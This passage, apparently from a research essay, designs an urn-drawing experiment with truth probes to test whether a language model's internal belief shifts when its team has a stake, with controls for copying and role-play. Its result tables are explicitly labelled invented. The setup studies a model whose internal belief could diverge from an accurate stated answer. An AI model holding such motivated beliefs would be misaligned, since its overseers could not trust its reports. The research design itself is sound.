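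An urn makes the evidence exact. Urn A contains 70% red balls and urn B 30%. Someone picks an urn at random and draws five balls, putting each one back, and gets two red and three blue. The odds for urn A are

(0.7² × 0.3³) / (0.3² × 0.7³) = 0.3 / 0.7

which gives it a probability of 30%. A coin toss then decides whether the model's team wins or loses if the urn is A. The model's own score depends only on naming the right urn. Both versions of the prompt mention urn A, so a head that copies any named option would affect them equally.

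Researchers would then score "The urn is A" with a truth probe. These are invented results:

| What happens | Score if the team wins with A | Score if the team loses with A | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake has no effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | B, B |
| The network copies the named urn | 0.6 | 0.6 | A, A |
| Override | 0.3 | 0.3 | A, B |
| Motivated belief | 0.6 | 0.3 | A, B |

The answers are the same in the last two rows, and only the score separates them.

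A rise in the probe's score from 0.3 to 0.6 would need several checks. The probe might respond to good news, so the prompt should also include facts that are bad for the team, such as a loss in an earlier round, and the probe should still score false good news as false. The probe must also respond to evidence. Replacing one blue ball with a red one raises the probability of urn A from 30% to 70%, and a probe whose score doesn't change in response can't show that a stake has no effect. Researchers can also use this comparison to measure the stake's effect by how much extra evidence would have moved the score as far.

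Researchers can test whether a model uses its representation of the probability of urn A by asking for the chance that the next ball is red. If urn A is 70% red and the other urn is 30% red, the answer is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% when urn A has a 30% probability, and 54% when it has a 60% probability. A model that believes more strongly in urn A should therefore give a higher chance of red, and moving the representation back to its old value should undo the increase.

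A score that doesn't change with the stake could mean that the model's beliefs are accurate despite a motive, or that it has no motive. Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about paying models applies here. To test for a motive, researchers could offer the model a separate choice between two otherwise equal options, one of which earns its team points. If the model doesn't choose that option, they could train it on unrelated choices to favour its team, freeze the weights and then run the urn test. Training on the urn stake directly wouldn't work, because the reward wouldn't depend on the model's answer.

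To test for role-play, another version of the prompt would give the model no team and ask it to speak as Sam, a supporter who hopes for urn A. Sam's hopes provide no more evidence than the coin toss does. If the score for urn A rises as much for Sam as for the model's own team, role-play explains the result at least as well as motivated belief does.
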